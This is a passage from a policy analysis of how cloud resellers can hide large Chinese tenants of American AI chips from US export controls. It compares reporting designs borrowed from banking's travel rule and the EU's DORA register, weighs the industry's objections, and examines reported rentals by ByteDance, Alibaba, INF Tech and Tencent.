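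The last row shows the running example, with a non-American operator. Nobody in the chain would have had any duty, even though every chip in the building came from an American designer. This is why the export rule of November 2026 starts from the chips.

BIS's definitions leave unclear whether the second reseller counts as a foreign reseller. The preamble to the draft rule describes a foreign reseller as a foreign person with an account at a US provider, and the second reseller has no such account. The definition in the rule says only that the foreign reseller has set up an account in order to supply others, which the second reseller has also done. Under the preamble's narrower description, the first reseller would have to identify the second one as its customer, and nobody would have to identify the developer.

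This gap may matter more than its size suggests. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and other Chinese companies seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It suggests that they avoid data centres in the United States because Washington can collect intelligence more easily there. If so, a rule that covers American providers well would give large Chinese tenants another reason to rent from non-American ones.

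### What researchers have proposed

Egan and Heim's scheme, published in October 2023, three months before the Commerce draft, called for closer checks on fewer customers. They suggested a threshold at about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. GPT-4's training had cost an estimated $50 million, so only a handful of developers would have reached it. They thought Commerce could combine this with the 2021 order by checking every customer lightly and investigating the largest users thoroughly.

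In the thorough version, the provider would collect the customer's incorporation papers, tax number and lists of directors, along with the birth dates, nationalities and home addresses of its key people and owners. It would verify these against government registers and ask in general terms what the computing was for. It would report to the government any customer that matched a high-risk profile, for example because the source of its money was unclear or because it wanted far more computing than a leading model normally needs.

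The paper says little about resale. Its checklist has the provider look into "sublessors" of the computing where relevant, but doesn't say how far along the chain to go or what to do if a sublessor won't answer. The paper also suggests that officials might search the dark web for undisclosed resale of large amounts of computing, so it clearly assumes that some tenants will resell capacity secretly.

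They worried more about a tenant that splits its work among several providers. As a remedy, they proposed that providers share information, perhaps through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies compare customer lists and learn only which names appear on both. The companies would need guidance on competition law, since rivals don't normally compare customer lists. Resale weakens this remedy. If one operator rents to a reseller in Singapore and another to a reseller in Dubai, the two lists have no name in common, even if the same developer is using both sets of chips. The resellers would have to join the comparison as well.

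Egan and Heim also hoped that a new US register of company owners, due to open in January 2024, would make shell companies less of a problem. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to the register, so a seller checking an American shell company today has much less information to use than Egan and Heim expected.

Later proposals mostly keep the same structure. Heim and Egan's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* presents the scheme as an addition to the checks that the 2023 order called for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds a check of customers' identities against international watchlists. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, backs the policy researcher Asad Ramzanali's proposal that cloud providers verify who is using their infrastructure and report it to federal authorities.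 It notes that both the Trump and Biden administrations had already proposed something similar.

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House and would bring remote access within US export controls. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* expects that implementing the act would require more customer identification checks, although the act is not itself an identification scheme.

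Avellar and Grunewald add an audit. A cloud provider would calculate each customer's computing use by multiplying together the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed achieved, and the seconds of use. An auditor would compare the result with the provider's bills and allocation logs. In the running example, 1,000 H100s at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would perform about 10^24 operations in a 30-day month. The operator's logs would support that figure, and the auditor would attribute all of it to the reseller, because the reseller is the operator's customer.

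The difficulty of the reseller's own check would depend on what it sells. *Beyond Training* points out that training usually involves a large, identifiable customer committed to a long job, while requests to run a finished model are very numerous and often come from software. A reseller that rents 1,000 chips to one developer has a single company to investigate, but one that divides the same chips among 5,000 small users would need automated checks.

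### Passing the name back along the chain

If each seller identifies its customer and keeps the record itself, a government still has to ask the sellers one by one. In a stronger version, each seller passes the end tenant's identity to its own supplier until the name reaches the operator and then the government. Resellers could no longer keep their customer lists private, but an official in Malaysia would no longer need to request the name from Singapore.

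The training reports in the 2024 draft used this approach, but only for one link in the chain of sellers and only for very large training runs. Nobody appears to have proposed it for AI computing in general. Payments and European finance have similar systems, and either could serve as a template.

The payments version is the "travel rule", which requires a customer's details to accompany a payment through every bank that handles it. In the United States the rule has applied since 1996 to transfers of $3,000 or more. The sending bank must include the payer's name, address and account number, the amount and date, the identity of the receiving bank, and whatever details it has of the person being paid. The EU requires a further identifier for the payer, such as an official document number or a date and place of birth.

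Each bank is liable for its own part. The sending bank must get the payer's identity right. In the United States, a bank in the middle must pass on all the information it receives but has no duty to look for what is missing. EU law is stricter. Banks in the middle and at the receiving end must have procedures to detect blank fields, and must then decide whether to reject the payment, hold it or ask for the details. If another bank keeps sending incomplete payments, they must warn it, report it to the authorities, and eventually restrict or end the relationship.

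Compliance has been mixed. For years, banks could send the customer's details in one message and move the money through other banks in a second message that had no field for those details, so the banks in the middle saw only the names of other banks. Swift, the network that carries the messages, introduced a format with the missing fields in November 2009. Some banks also deleted names on purpose. Lloyds agreed to pay $350 million in 2009 for removing details from payments linked to Iran and Sudan, and BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion in 2014 in a case that included similar conduct.

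Cryptocurrency exchanges came under the international version of the rule in 2019. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, found in 2025 that almost three-quarters of the jurisdictions it surveyed had passed the necessary laws. More than half of the jurisdictions with such laws had taken no supervisory action on them. Enforcement was still this limited after six years, even though the industry had standard software and a strong incentive to look respectable to banks.

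Even though tenants pay through banks, the operator can't use the travel rule to identify a reseller's tenants, because the reseller's payment to the operator correctly names the reseller as the payer.

### The European register of subcontractors

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since 17 January 2025. Regulators wanted it partly because many of these companies depend on the same few cloud providers, often without knowing it. Each company must keep a register of its IT service contracts and give it to its supervisor.

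For each contract, the register lists a reference number, the supplier's identification code, the type of service, the dates, the cost, the countries involved and the business function that depends on it. If the function is critical or important, the register must also list the subcontractors that the service depends on. The direct supplier has rank 1, its subcontractor rank 2, and so on. Each entry also names the company that receives the subcontracted service, so an official can rebuild the chain of suppliers.

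The financial company is responsible for the register and remains fully responsible for its legal duties when it buys services from others. It therefore has to get the subcontractors' names from its suppliers, usually by writing the requirement into contracts. A supplier that refuses may lose the financial company's business.

Before the register became compulsory, the European supervisory authorities ran a trial with about 1,000 financial companies that volunteered. Only 6.5% of the registers they analysed passed all 116 data-quality checks, although half of the rest failed fewer than five. The checks looked for things like missing or badly formatted entries, so a false name in the correct format would have passed. The registers were still good enough for the authorities to use in November 2025, when they designated 19 suppliers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google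 and Microsoft.

The authorities had also wanted detailed rules on how banks should monitor the whole chain of subcontractors. The European Commission rejected the article containing those rules in 2025 because it went beyond the powers in the act. Even in a heavily regulated industry, it was easier to establish a requirement to list the companies in a chain than a requirement to monitor them.

Under DORA, a bank also reports on its suppliers, whereas in a tenancy report an operator would report on its customers. The bank has good reason to want to know which suppliers could bring down its payment system. An operator would be asking about its customers' customers, whose identity doesn't affect whether its servers work. A closer equivalent to DORA would have the AI developer file a register of everyone it rents from, which would help with honest developers.

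### The design applied to the example chain

For computing, a government could take the direction and the shared liability from the travel rule, and the ranks and identification codes from DORA. It could require an entry for any tenancy above some threshold, with the contents of a tenancy report and an identification code for the tenant. The developer would give these details to the reseller, which would check them and send them to the operator. The operator would add an entry for the reseller and file both entries with the government.

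| Holder of the file | Entry for the reseller | Entry for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller | Its own details | Checked against the developer's papers |
| Operator | Checked against the reseller's papers | Copied from the reseller |
| Government | Copied from the operator | Copied from the operator |
| Broker | From its own dealings | From its own dealings, and sent to nobody |

The government would now have the developer's name without sending anyone to Singapore. But only one company in the reporting chain has checked it.

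If the developer hides its Chinese parent and the reseller believes it, the same false entry ends up in the files of the reseller, the operator and the government. An auditor who compared the files would find nothing wrong, but their agreement is very weak evidence that the entry is correct, because the operator's and the government's files are copies of the reseller's.

A lie in the middle of the chain is easier to catch. If the reseller knows about the Chinese parent but leaves it out of the entry it sends, its own file or emails may still contain the truth. The banks that deleted names were in this position, and investigators could use the banks' internal records against them. The broker's file could also help, because the broker dealt with the developer separately. A government that wanted this check would have to require brokers to keep their records, which a duty on sellers alone would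 not do.

If the reseller reports how many chips each customer rents, the operator can compare the total with the number it supplies. An operator supplying 1,000 chips can ask about the other 400 if the reseller's entries account for only 600. This check can reveal a tenant the reseller forgot to list, but not a developer that quietly rents half its chips to a fourth company, because the developer's entry still lists all 1,000.

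The identification codes could limit the spread of some false entries. DORA accepts the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that financial companies already use worldwide. Its public records can include a company's direct and ultimate parents, and officials could look up the developer's code there rather than rely on the reseller's copy. But companies supply the parent information themselves, and although an issuer checks it, they can give reasons for leaving it out. A carefully built shell company might also have a valid code.

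Liability could follow the payments model or the DORA model. Under the payments model, the reseller would be liable for checking the developer, and the operator for noticing blank fields and passing the entry on. Under the DORA model, one company would be liable for the whole register. If that company were the operator, it would again have a reason to forbid resale.

Passing names along the chain could also be slow. If each company had 15 days to pass an entry on, as foreign resellers did in the 2024 draft, the fourth company's name could take up to 45 days to go from the developer to the reseller, then to the operator and then to the government. A tenant on a one-month rental could have finished by then. The government could instead require the entry to reach the operator before the tenant gets a log-in, much as a European bank can hold a payment until missing details arrive. A wait of a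 few days would hardly matter for a two-year reservation, but it would be much harder to accept for a company that rents chips by the hour.

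## The case against compulsory reporting along the chain

Comments on the November 2026 rule are not due until 19 January 2027, so the fullest version of the industry's case is probably still in the comments trade associations filed on the Commerce draft in April 2024. That draft was meant mainly to catch hackers, and some of the associations' points are much stronger against it than against a register of large AI tenants.

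### What it costs to check a customer

The most detailed figures are in i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). The coalition represents web hosts, data centres and cloud companies, most of them small or medium-sized. It contrasted Commerce's estimate of 20 minutes, or $39, per customer with a 2022 survey of global banks, in which a single review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks, and banks have more to check than cloud companies do.

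The coalition also reported one member's estimate that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up an identification programme. It gave no breakdown, but it reasoned that sign-up pages now collect little beyond what is needed to take a payment, so the company would have to hire a verification firm and rebuild the whole sign-up process around it. The company would have to verify American customers too, because it can't tell who is foreign without checking everybody.

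Most of this cost depends on the number of customers, so a size threshold would remove it. At the running example's price, a week's rent on one eight-chip server is about $3,600, less than the $4,500 cost of a review. But $4,500 is 0.02% of the $23 million the developer pays a year. An operator with five tenants as large as the developer could pay a law firm $22,500 to check all of them, without changing its sign-up page.

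The delay is a stronger objection. A block of 1,000 chips earns about $64,000 a day, so leaving it idle would cost nearly $2 million during the shortest review in the survey and more than $13 million during the longest. An operator could reduce the idle time by starting the check during negotiations or by letting the tenant in provisionally, though provisional access risks giving a month of computing to a company the operator later has to remove.

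Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for lighter duties on small companies if the Commerce Department insisted on identity checks. For AI computing, this would be a mistake if "small" meant the size of the seller. The Singapore reseller might have four employees and one customer renting 1,000 chips. A threshold based on the size of the rental would still cover that reseller and would exempt a much larger company that rents only to students.

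### Whether the checks would catch anyone

The trade associations also argued that the checks wouldn't work. They relied heavily on the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a panel of industry executives that advises the White House. In 2023 the committee concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign abuse of American infrastructure. Attackers can use stolen identities or break into someone else's account. CCIA (2024), an association whose members include large cloud companies, warned that demand for convincing false identities would grow, and that companies would pay for the checks with money they now spend on detecting attacks.

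This is a good argument about hackers, who may need only one cheap server for an afternoon. It is weaker for a tenant above the November rule's threshold, who pays nearly $18 million a year and can't do that with a stolen credit card. But such a tenant can also afford a properly registered shell company, so the associations are right that identity checks work best on people who aren't hiding.

Small renters probably matter little for export control. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* estimates that the computing China reportedly rents could increase its total supply by at least 60% in 2026. If a few very large companies rent most of that computing, a government could ignore everyone below the reporting threshold and miss little of it.

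Under Voci's own proposed threshold, a provider would report only when a foreign customer trained a model using 10^26 operations on export-controlled chips within a limited period, such as three months. Doing that in three months at 40% of peak speed would take about 32,000 H100s and cost roughly $185 million in rent. The chip count is more than 40 times the number at which the November rule applies, so the developer in the running example would be far below Voci's threshold.

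He also wanted to limit the reports to customers based in particular countries of concern, and to include only the amount of computing and the type of hardware. He proposed the second limit because a provider doesn't normally see how a customer trains or protects its model. That is reasonable, and a tenancy report doesn't need those details. The country limit is more of a problem, since the operator's customer in the example is based in Singapore.

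### Keeping customer lists from competitors

The i2Coalition said that making resellers give their customer lists to their suppliers would significantly harm the resellers commercially, because the suppliers could then try to win those customers.

Confidential filing would address most of this. The reseller could send the developer's details directly to the government, receive a reference number, and pass that number to the operator. The operator would include it in its own report, and officials could match the two filings without the operator ever seeing the developer's name.

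The November rule makes the operator responsible for knowing whether a large tenant is Chinese, but an operator with only a reference number couldn't check the tenant's ownership and might reasonably refuse the business. The government would have to tell the operator whether the tenant needed a licence, and let it rely on the answer. BIS would then be screening tenants itself, which is a bigger job than receiving reports.

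### Privacy law

Some objections apply to reports on tenants of any size. Voci pointed to the Stored Communications Act, an American privacy law that bars cloud companies from giving customer records to the government unless there is legal process, the customer consents or one of a few narrow exceptions applies. He said Commerce had to explain how reports on training runs could be lawful under the Act.

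Consent is the easiest way round this, because an operator can make it a condition of the contract. In a chain, the reseller's contract with the developer would need the same condition, because a reseller may not be able to consent on the developer's behalf. The act generally allows a company to give a customer's name to another company, so the reseller could give the developer's name to the operator. The problem would arise when the operator passed it to the federal government.

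Compulsory reporting could also conflict with European privacy law. CCIA noted that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. A company's registered name and number and the chips it rents are mostly not personal data, but the names and home addresses of its owners are. A European operator can't rely on an American order alone as a legal duty under the GDPR, though it could rely on a European law. Shorter forms and a reporting threshold would help, but neither would resolve the problem for owners who are private individuals.

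The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* also raised the concern that large stores of customer data would attract government orders and cyberattacks. A register limited to large AI tenants would hold far fewer names and leave out bloggers and activists. But it might be a more attractive target for a foreign intelligence service, because it would show who was building large models and where.

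The i2Coalition and CCIA doubted that Commerce had the legal power to issue the draft. The draft relied on an emergency-powers law that covers transactions with a foreign interest, but its checks would have covered Americans as well. The November rule avoids that argument by relying on export-control law. A general register might consist mostly of entries that have nothing to do with China, and would probably need a new act of Congress.

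### Foreign governments and lost business

CCIA feared that foreign governments would demand the data that resellers had collected in their countries, or copy the American rule and use it to find dissidents and journalists. A size threshold would exclude nearly all dissidents, since hardly any of them rent 760 H100s. It wouldn't help a French AI company that doesn't want a Malaysian ministry, or a local competitor with contacts there, to know how much computing it has. Confidential filing doesn't help either if the company is worried about the government itself. This seems to me the strongest objection to reporting as such. The usual protections, such as limits on who may read the register and penalties for leaks, depend on trusting the government that makes them.

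The associations also expected customers to move to foreign providers that asked for less information. Voci said that foreign providers generally did not verify identity, and that cloud computing lacked international agreements like those that support identity checks in banking. The i2Coalition thought business customers would have the strongest reason to leave, because they have the most sensitive ownership information.

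This argument is strong against a duty that covers only American companies. It is much weaker if the duty applies wherever American chips are rented out, because a rival in Malaysia or Dubai that rents out Nvidia hardware would have to report the same information. Customers could then escape reporting only by using non-American chips.

In a statement quoted by Zuhair in *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*, Nvidia defended selling to clouds outside controlled countries, said that export controls had already given up the Chinese market to foreign competitors, and warned against losing the rest of Asia. This is mainly an argument against refusing customers, which reporting a tenant doesn't require. But a Chinese tenant that sees the reporting form may well assume that a refusal will follow, and start looking for Huawei chips.

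### Looking for abuse instead of names

The trade associations' preferred alternative was the Commerce draft's exemption for providers that were good at detecting abuse. They wanted this to become the main approach, with clearer standards and some protection against Commerce withdrawing an exemption without warning. IST, a security think tank, was studying whether providers could qualify through a consortium.

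This may be the better approach for hacking, because an attack can produce recognisable traffic. But training a model for a Chinese company looks much the same as training one for a French company, so a provider could have an excellent abuse programme and still not know who its largest tenant was.

### The Cloud Security Act

Voluntary reporting is another alternative. The Cloud Security Act would let American cloud companies tell Commerce when they suspect that customers associated with US adversaries are misusing their services, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026). The bill would add exceptions to the Stored Communications Act so that companies could report without worrying about breaking that law, but it would not require them to report.

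Accounts of the bill differ on this point. Moolenaar, its cosponsor, said in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) that it would require companies to verify their users' identities, and Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) also described its checks as compulsory. Both descriptions fit a January draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), which would have required providers to verify their foreign customers and notify the intelligence agencies about any associated with specified foreign entities. But the official title of the bill Gottheimer introduced mentions only exceptions for notifications.

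The U.S. House of Representatives' record shows that the *Cloud Security Act* (2026) was introduced on 30 June 2026, has one cosponsor and was referred to the House Judiciary Committee. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Voluntary reporting would help most when an operator already had suspicions but its lawyer was telling it to keep quiet. It would do little in the running example. The reseller is a real company that pays on time, so the operator has nothing to report. If the operator did become suspicious, a report might cost it $23 million a year and could be evidence that it had the "knowledge" that makes a licence necessary under the November rule. A Malaysian operator with no American parent also probably doesn't need an exception to an American privacy law to write to BIS.

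The bill could still be useful to people who want compulsory reports, since a duty to report would run into the same privacy law.

### Vetting by the chip seller

Nvidia told Zuhair that its field operations, finance and compliance teams evaluate and clear every cloud partner before the partner can receive Nvidia's products, directly or through a server maker. This vetting has some advantages over a government register, because Nvidia deals with most of the relevant operators, it can refuse to supply them, and no tenant's name has to go to a ministry.

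But Nvidia clears the company that will receive the chips before many of that company's tenants have arrived. An operator can pass every check in March and sign the Singapore reseller in June. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in whether a partner passes, and its statement didn't say what a partner had to show to do so. Clearance hasn't ruled out Chinese tenants, since one cleared partner reportedly served ByteDance when US rules allowed it.

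In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had gone further and told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. The demand applied only to new contracts, and Nvidia's sales and regional teams passed it on verbally, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the same report, adds that those teams also monitor compliance and that the demand covers customers worldwide.

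It isn't clear what the 51% measures. Stan refers to services, while Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, calls it a revenue threshold. The difference could be large. Suppose the operator in Malaysia rents all 1,000 of its AI chips directly to a Chinese company for $23 million a year, and also earns a little over $24 million from web hosting for local shops. It would pass a revenue test even though the Chinese company rents all of its AI chips.

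Nvidia does learn something from a revenue test. To calculate the Chinese share of its revenue, an operator has to sort its customers by nationality, which it may never have done before. The test would also expose a data centre built entirely for one openly Chinese tenant, because that share would be 100%.

The 51% test reveals very little about individual tenants when an operator has many customers. An operator with 10,000 H100-class chips could rent 4,900 of them to a single Chinese company and pass. That is about 77 million TPP, more than six times the November rule's threshold. Another operator could fail because it had hundreds of small Chinese customers, none near the threshold. If the Chinese-owned developer rents through the Singapore reseller, the operator's accounts show revenue from Singapore, so the whole $23 million counts towards the 51%.

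Nvidia can also stop supplying a whole region. On 26 November, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) relayed a report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. BIS had just begun to require licences for all four countries, which may be the reason. A halt like this affects an operator with no Chinese tenants as much as one with only Chinese tenants, and the 1,000 chips already in the Malaysian hall keep running for whoever is renting them.

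## Do intermediaries hide large users in practice?

The argument about who should report depends on the assumption that other companies hide large tenants in practice. Journalists have followed four large rentals closely enough to test this, all by Chinese tenants using American chips outside China. The operator in Norway almost certainly knew who its tenant was, but the operator in Japan may not have.

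### Nscale and ByteDance

Nscale, a London neocloud, rents out chips at a data centre in Glomfjord, Norway. On 18 September 2026 it filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to list its shares in New York. In it, Nscale warned investors that it relied on a few customers, but did not name the largest. Five days later the Financial Times identified Nscale's largest customer of 2025 as Spring (SG), a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok.

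*ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) traces Spring's name through the filings. It appears in a $105 million loan agreement, first signed in June 2025 and included as an exhibit to Nscale's draft registration statement. The loan financed 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips at Glomfjord, and the agreement refers to a cloud services contract between Spring and an Nscale company. Neither the exhibit nor the prospectus mentions ByteDance. A reader could have found Spring in the exhibit, but would have needed company records or a newspaper to link it to ByteDance.

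Spring supplied about $24 million of Nscale's $33 million revenue in 2025, or 73%, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). A B200 can do roughly 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000. The 2,304 chips together have a TPP of about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

Nscale almost certainly knew who was behind Spring. In April 2025, two months before the loan, it was trying to raise about $2.7 billion based on a pending partnership with ByteDance, according to an offering document described in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Nscale Chases ByteDance Deal and $1.8 Billion in Debt* (2025). ByteDance confirmed the talks and disputed only the size of the deal, saying that a figure of $2 billion "significantly overstates" it, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Nscale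 Looks to Raise US$2.7bn to Build AI Infrastructure*. Anyone Nscale showed that document would also have seen the tenant's name.

This chain had no reseller, and the operator was not deceived. Nscale left ByteDance's name out of the public filings, and no US rule required Nscale to tell BIS. The Financial Times described the arrangement as legal.

That changed in November. *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Nscale must apply for a US licence to keep supplying ByteDance from Norway and Iceland. The application would present the tenancy to BIS about a year and a half after Nscale signed the loan.

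Nscale has signed more such deals. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance* (2026) relayed a report of the undisclosed contracts on 1 December. In one, Tencent plans to lease about 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026). The agreements are at different stages, so some of the $3 billion may never result in computing that anyone uses. Here too, the operator knows which companies it is dealing with, but the public learned about the deals from journalists.

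### INF Tech in Indonesia

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai AI start-up, had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta. Their operator, the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, had bought them in 32 racks of 72 for about $100 million. The seller was Aivres, a California server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, one of China's largest server makers.

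In this chain, the intermediary stood between Nvidia and the operator. Nvidia supplied Aivres, Aivres supplied Indosat, and Indosat rented the machines to INF Tech, so Indosat knew its tenant. An official who started from the sale of the chips would have correctly found an Indonesian telecoms company buying servers for Indonesia, but would have had to ask Indosat what it did with them.

At the time, US rules did not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Indonesia. The US government had blacklisted Inspur in 2023, but Aivres is an American company and was selling to an Indonesian company.

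### Megaspeed and Alibaba

The largest case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia servers, leased space for them in Southeast Asia and sold the computing. Reuters reviewed 110 of its internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, with a combined value of $13.3 billion. The main customer Reuters identified is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). (The headline figure is in Singapore dollars.)

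The $13.3 billion does not measure how much computing a hidden tenant rented, because it includes more than rent. Reuters' list of the largest entries, in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions. The larger entries for Apex add up to about $5.6 billion, the hardware orders to about $2.6 billion and the data-centre leases to about $1.9 billion. Much of this is probably the same computing counted when Apex agrees to pay for it, again when Megaspeed orders the servers, and again when Megaspeed leases data-centre space for them.

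Some of the entries seem to describe the same hardware. One agreement with Apex, for $445 million, covers 2,248 "computing modules". Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered the same number of servers with Nvidia H200 chips from Aivres, the company that supplied Indosat. The order was for $547 million, or about $243,000 a server. That is a plausible price for a machine with eight chips, so the servers would hold about 18,000 H200s in total.

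A second match is less obvious. Apex signed a supplement worth $1.1 billion for 44,820 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). Speedmatrix also ordered 249 Nvidia GB300 modules. If each module is a standard rack of 72 chips, it can do about 180 petaflops at 16 bits, and 249 times 180 is 44,820. Reuters did not draw this connection, and neither match proves that Speedmatrix received the machines or that Apex used them. But they suggest that Megaspeed was buying particular servers for a particular customer. At 16 bits, 44,820 petaflops is a TPP of about 717 million, or 60 times the November threshold.

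In March 2025 Megaspeed recorded a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex for 615 systems, and another entry of $1.52 billion for 440 systems. Reuters describes the second entry as a deposit in one of its two accounts and as an order in the other. Both entries come to about $3.45 million per system. Speedmatrix ordered GB300 modules at about $3.2 million each, before extra components. If the systems are similar racks, Apex was advancing roughly the price of the hardware.

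That could be ordinary financing, since an operator as small as Megaspeed might not be able to borrow that much. It also makes renting a chip harder to distinguish from buying one. US rules introduced in 2023 were meant to curb shipments of restricted chips acquired on behalf of Chinese companies, so an investigator would want to know who would own the racks when the agreement ended in March 2028.

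### Who could have named Alibaba

*Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times investigation that traced how Megaspeed ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba. Alibaba called the report "groundless". Megaspeed had Apex's name on its contracts, and it very probably also knew that Apex belonged to Alibaba, because companies usually ask where a $2 billion deposit comes from.

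Outsiders had much less information. One landlord, YTL DC South, agreed to provide 96 megawatts in Malaysia over seven years for $897 million. Allowing for cooling, that much power might run 60,000 H100-class chips. As a landlord, YTL needed to know only about its tenant, Megaspeed.

Megaspeed's corporate structure added another link. Reuters found about $300 million in cloud-services agreements between the group's Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries. If the Malaysian subsidiary sold computing to the Singapore one, which then sold it to Apex, a Malaysian official who asked the company running the servers who its customer was could have been told, truthfully, that it was Megaspeed. In that case, the Singapore reseller in the running example would be part of the operator's group. A rule that treated each corporate group as one entity would remove this link, but a rule that required each legal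 entity to report only its own customer would not.

Reuters could not establish who ultimately used the computing. Alibaba trains its own models but also runs one of China's largest clouds, so Apex could have been renting for Alibaba's engineers or for companies that buy computing from Alibaba. In the second case, even Megaspeed may not have known who those companies were, and a report that named only Alibaba would have appeared complete while leaving them out.

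Whether all this was lawful depends partly on who owned Megaspeed. Alibaba could lawfully rent chips abroad at the time, but if Megaspeed had a Chinese parent, shipments to it would have needed licences no matter who rented the chips. Reuters could not establish whether Megaspeed's suppliers had obtained any licences they needed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Reuters found nothing in the records to show that hardware reached China. The United States blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex in November 2026 over the risk of diversion. Alibaba disputes the blacklisting of Apex.

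### Datasection and Tencent

Datasection is a Japanese neocloud with Blackwell chips in Japan and Australia. It buys its own servers, some from the Taiwanese manufacturer Compal, according to Telecompaper's *DataSection deploys Nvidia B300 GPU servers to Japan's first AI data centre*. That makes Datasection the operator in this case rather than a broker.

The Financial Times reported that one large customer had signed contracts worth more than $1.2 billion for a significant portion of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the customer was Tencent and that it dealt with Datasection through a third party. Zuhair quotes the passage in *China's Tencent Gains Access to the "Banned" NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 AI Chips*. Even a tenth of the 15,000 chips would have a TPP of more than 50 million, over four times the November threshold.

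Of the four cases, only this one has a reported outside intermediary between the operator and the tenant. It also has the weakest evidence, because the link to Tencent comes from unnamed sources, whereas Spring and Apex appear in documents.

It isn't clear whether Datasection knew that the customer was Tencent. The third party may have signed in its own name without disclosing its customer, or it may have introduced Tencent and handled the contract for convenience. Datasection had a strong commercial reason to ask, since a company that fills much of its capacity with one customer needs to be sure that customer can pay. But a good enough bank guarantee from the intermediary could have satisfied Datasection without anyone being named.

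The Financial Times called the strategy legal, but under the November rule Datasection would need a licence if it knew Tencent was the tenant.

### Most of the operators knew

| Operator and tenant | Who signed with the operator | Did the operator know the tenant? | What a list of its direct customers would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nscale and ByteDance | Spring, a subsidiary | Almost certainly | Spring, and ByteDance if the list includes parents |
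| Indosat and INF Tech | INF Tech | Yes | INF Tech |
| Megaspeed and Alibaba | Apex, a subsidiary | Apex certainly, Alibaba very probably | Apex, and Alibaba if the list includes parents |
| Datasection and Tencent | A third party, reportedly | Not established | Possibly only the third party |

In the first three cases, the government lacked a name that the operator had, or could have had by asking one question. This weakens both the trade associations' objection that operators can't report what they don't know and the case for an elaborate system that passes names along a chain. Under a much simpler rule requiring operators to list every customer above a certain size and its ultimate parent, a government would probably have learned about ByteDance, INF Tech and Alibaba while the contracts were new.

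The customer's parent company is the most important part of the form. A register of customer names alone would have listed two Singapore companies that few officials had heard of. Even if Nscale had accurately reported "Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd." every quarter, an official sorting the register by country would have put 73% of Nscale's revenue under Singapore.

In these three cases the operator was the seller, so a duty on each seller to identify its own customer would have worked about as well as a duty on operators. The two approaches differ only for Datasection, where a seller's duty would have fallen on a third party that might be in any country. An operator's duty would have required Datasection to find out what that third party knew.

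Operators may still not report honestly. Nscale had a reason to keep its largest customer's name out of a prospectus, and Megaspeed is under investigation. An operator that profits from a tenant may prefer to describe it as "a Singapore technology company", so the official who receives the report still has to check it against company records. That is easier than discovering the tenancy without a lead, because a name such as Spring gives an investigator a starting point. The Financial Times traced that name to ByteDance within days of the prospectus.

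### Counts of chips and lists of countries

One might expect two wider efforts to show how common hidden tenants are. The first is by C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that uses public records to investigate illicit networks. Its September analysis covers how restricted Nvidia chips reach China, drawing on Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records.

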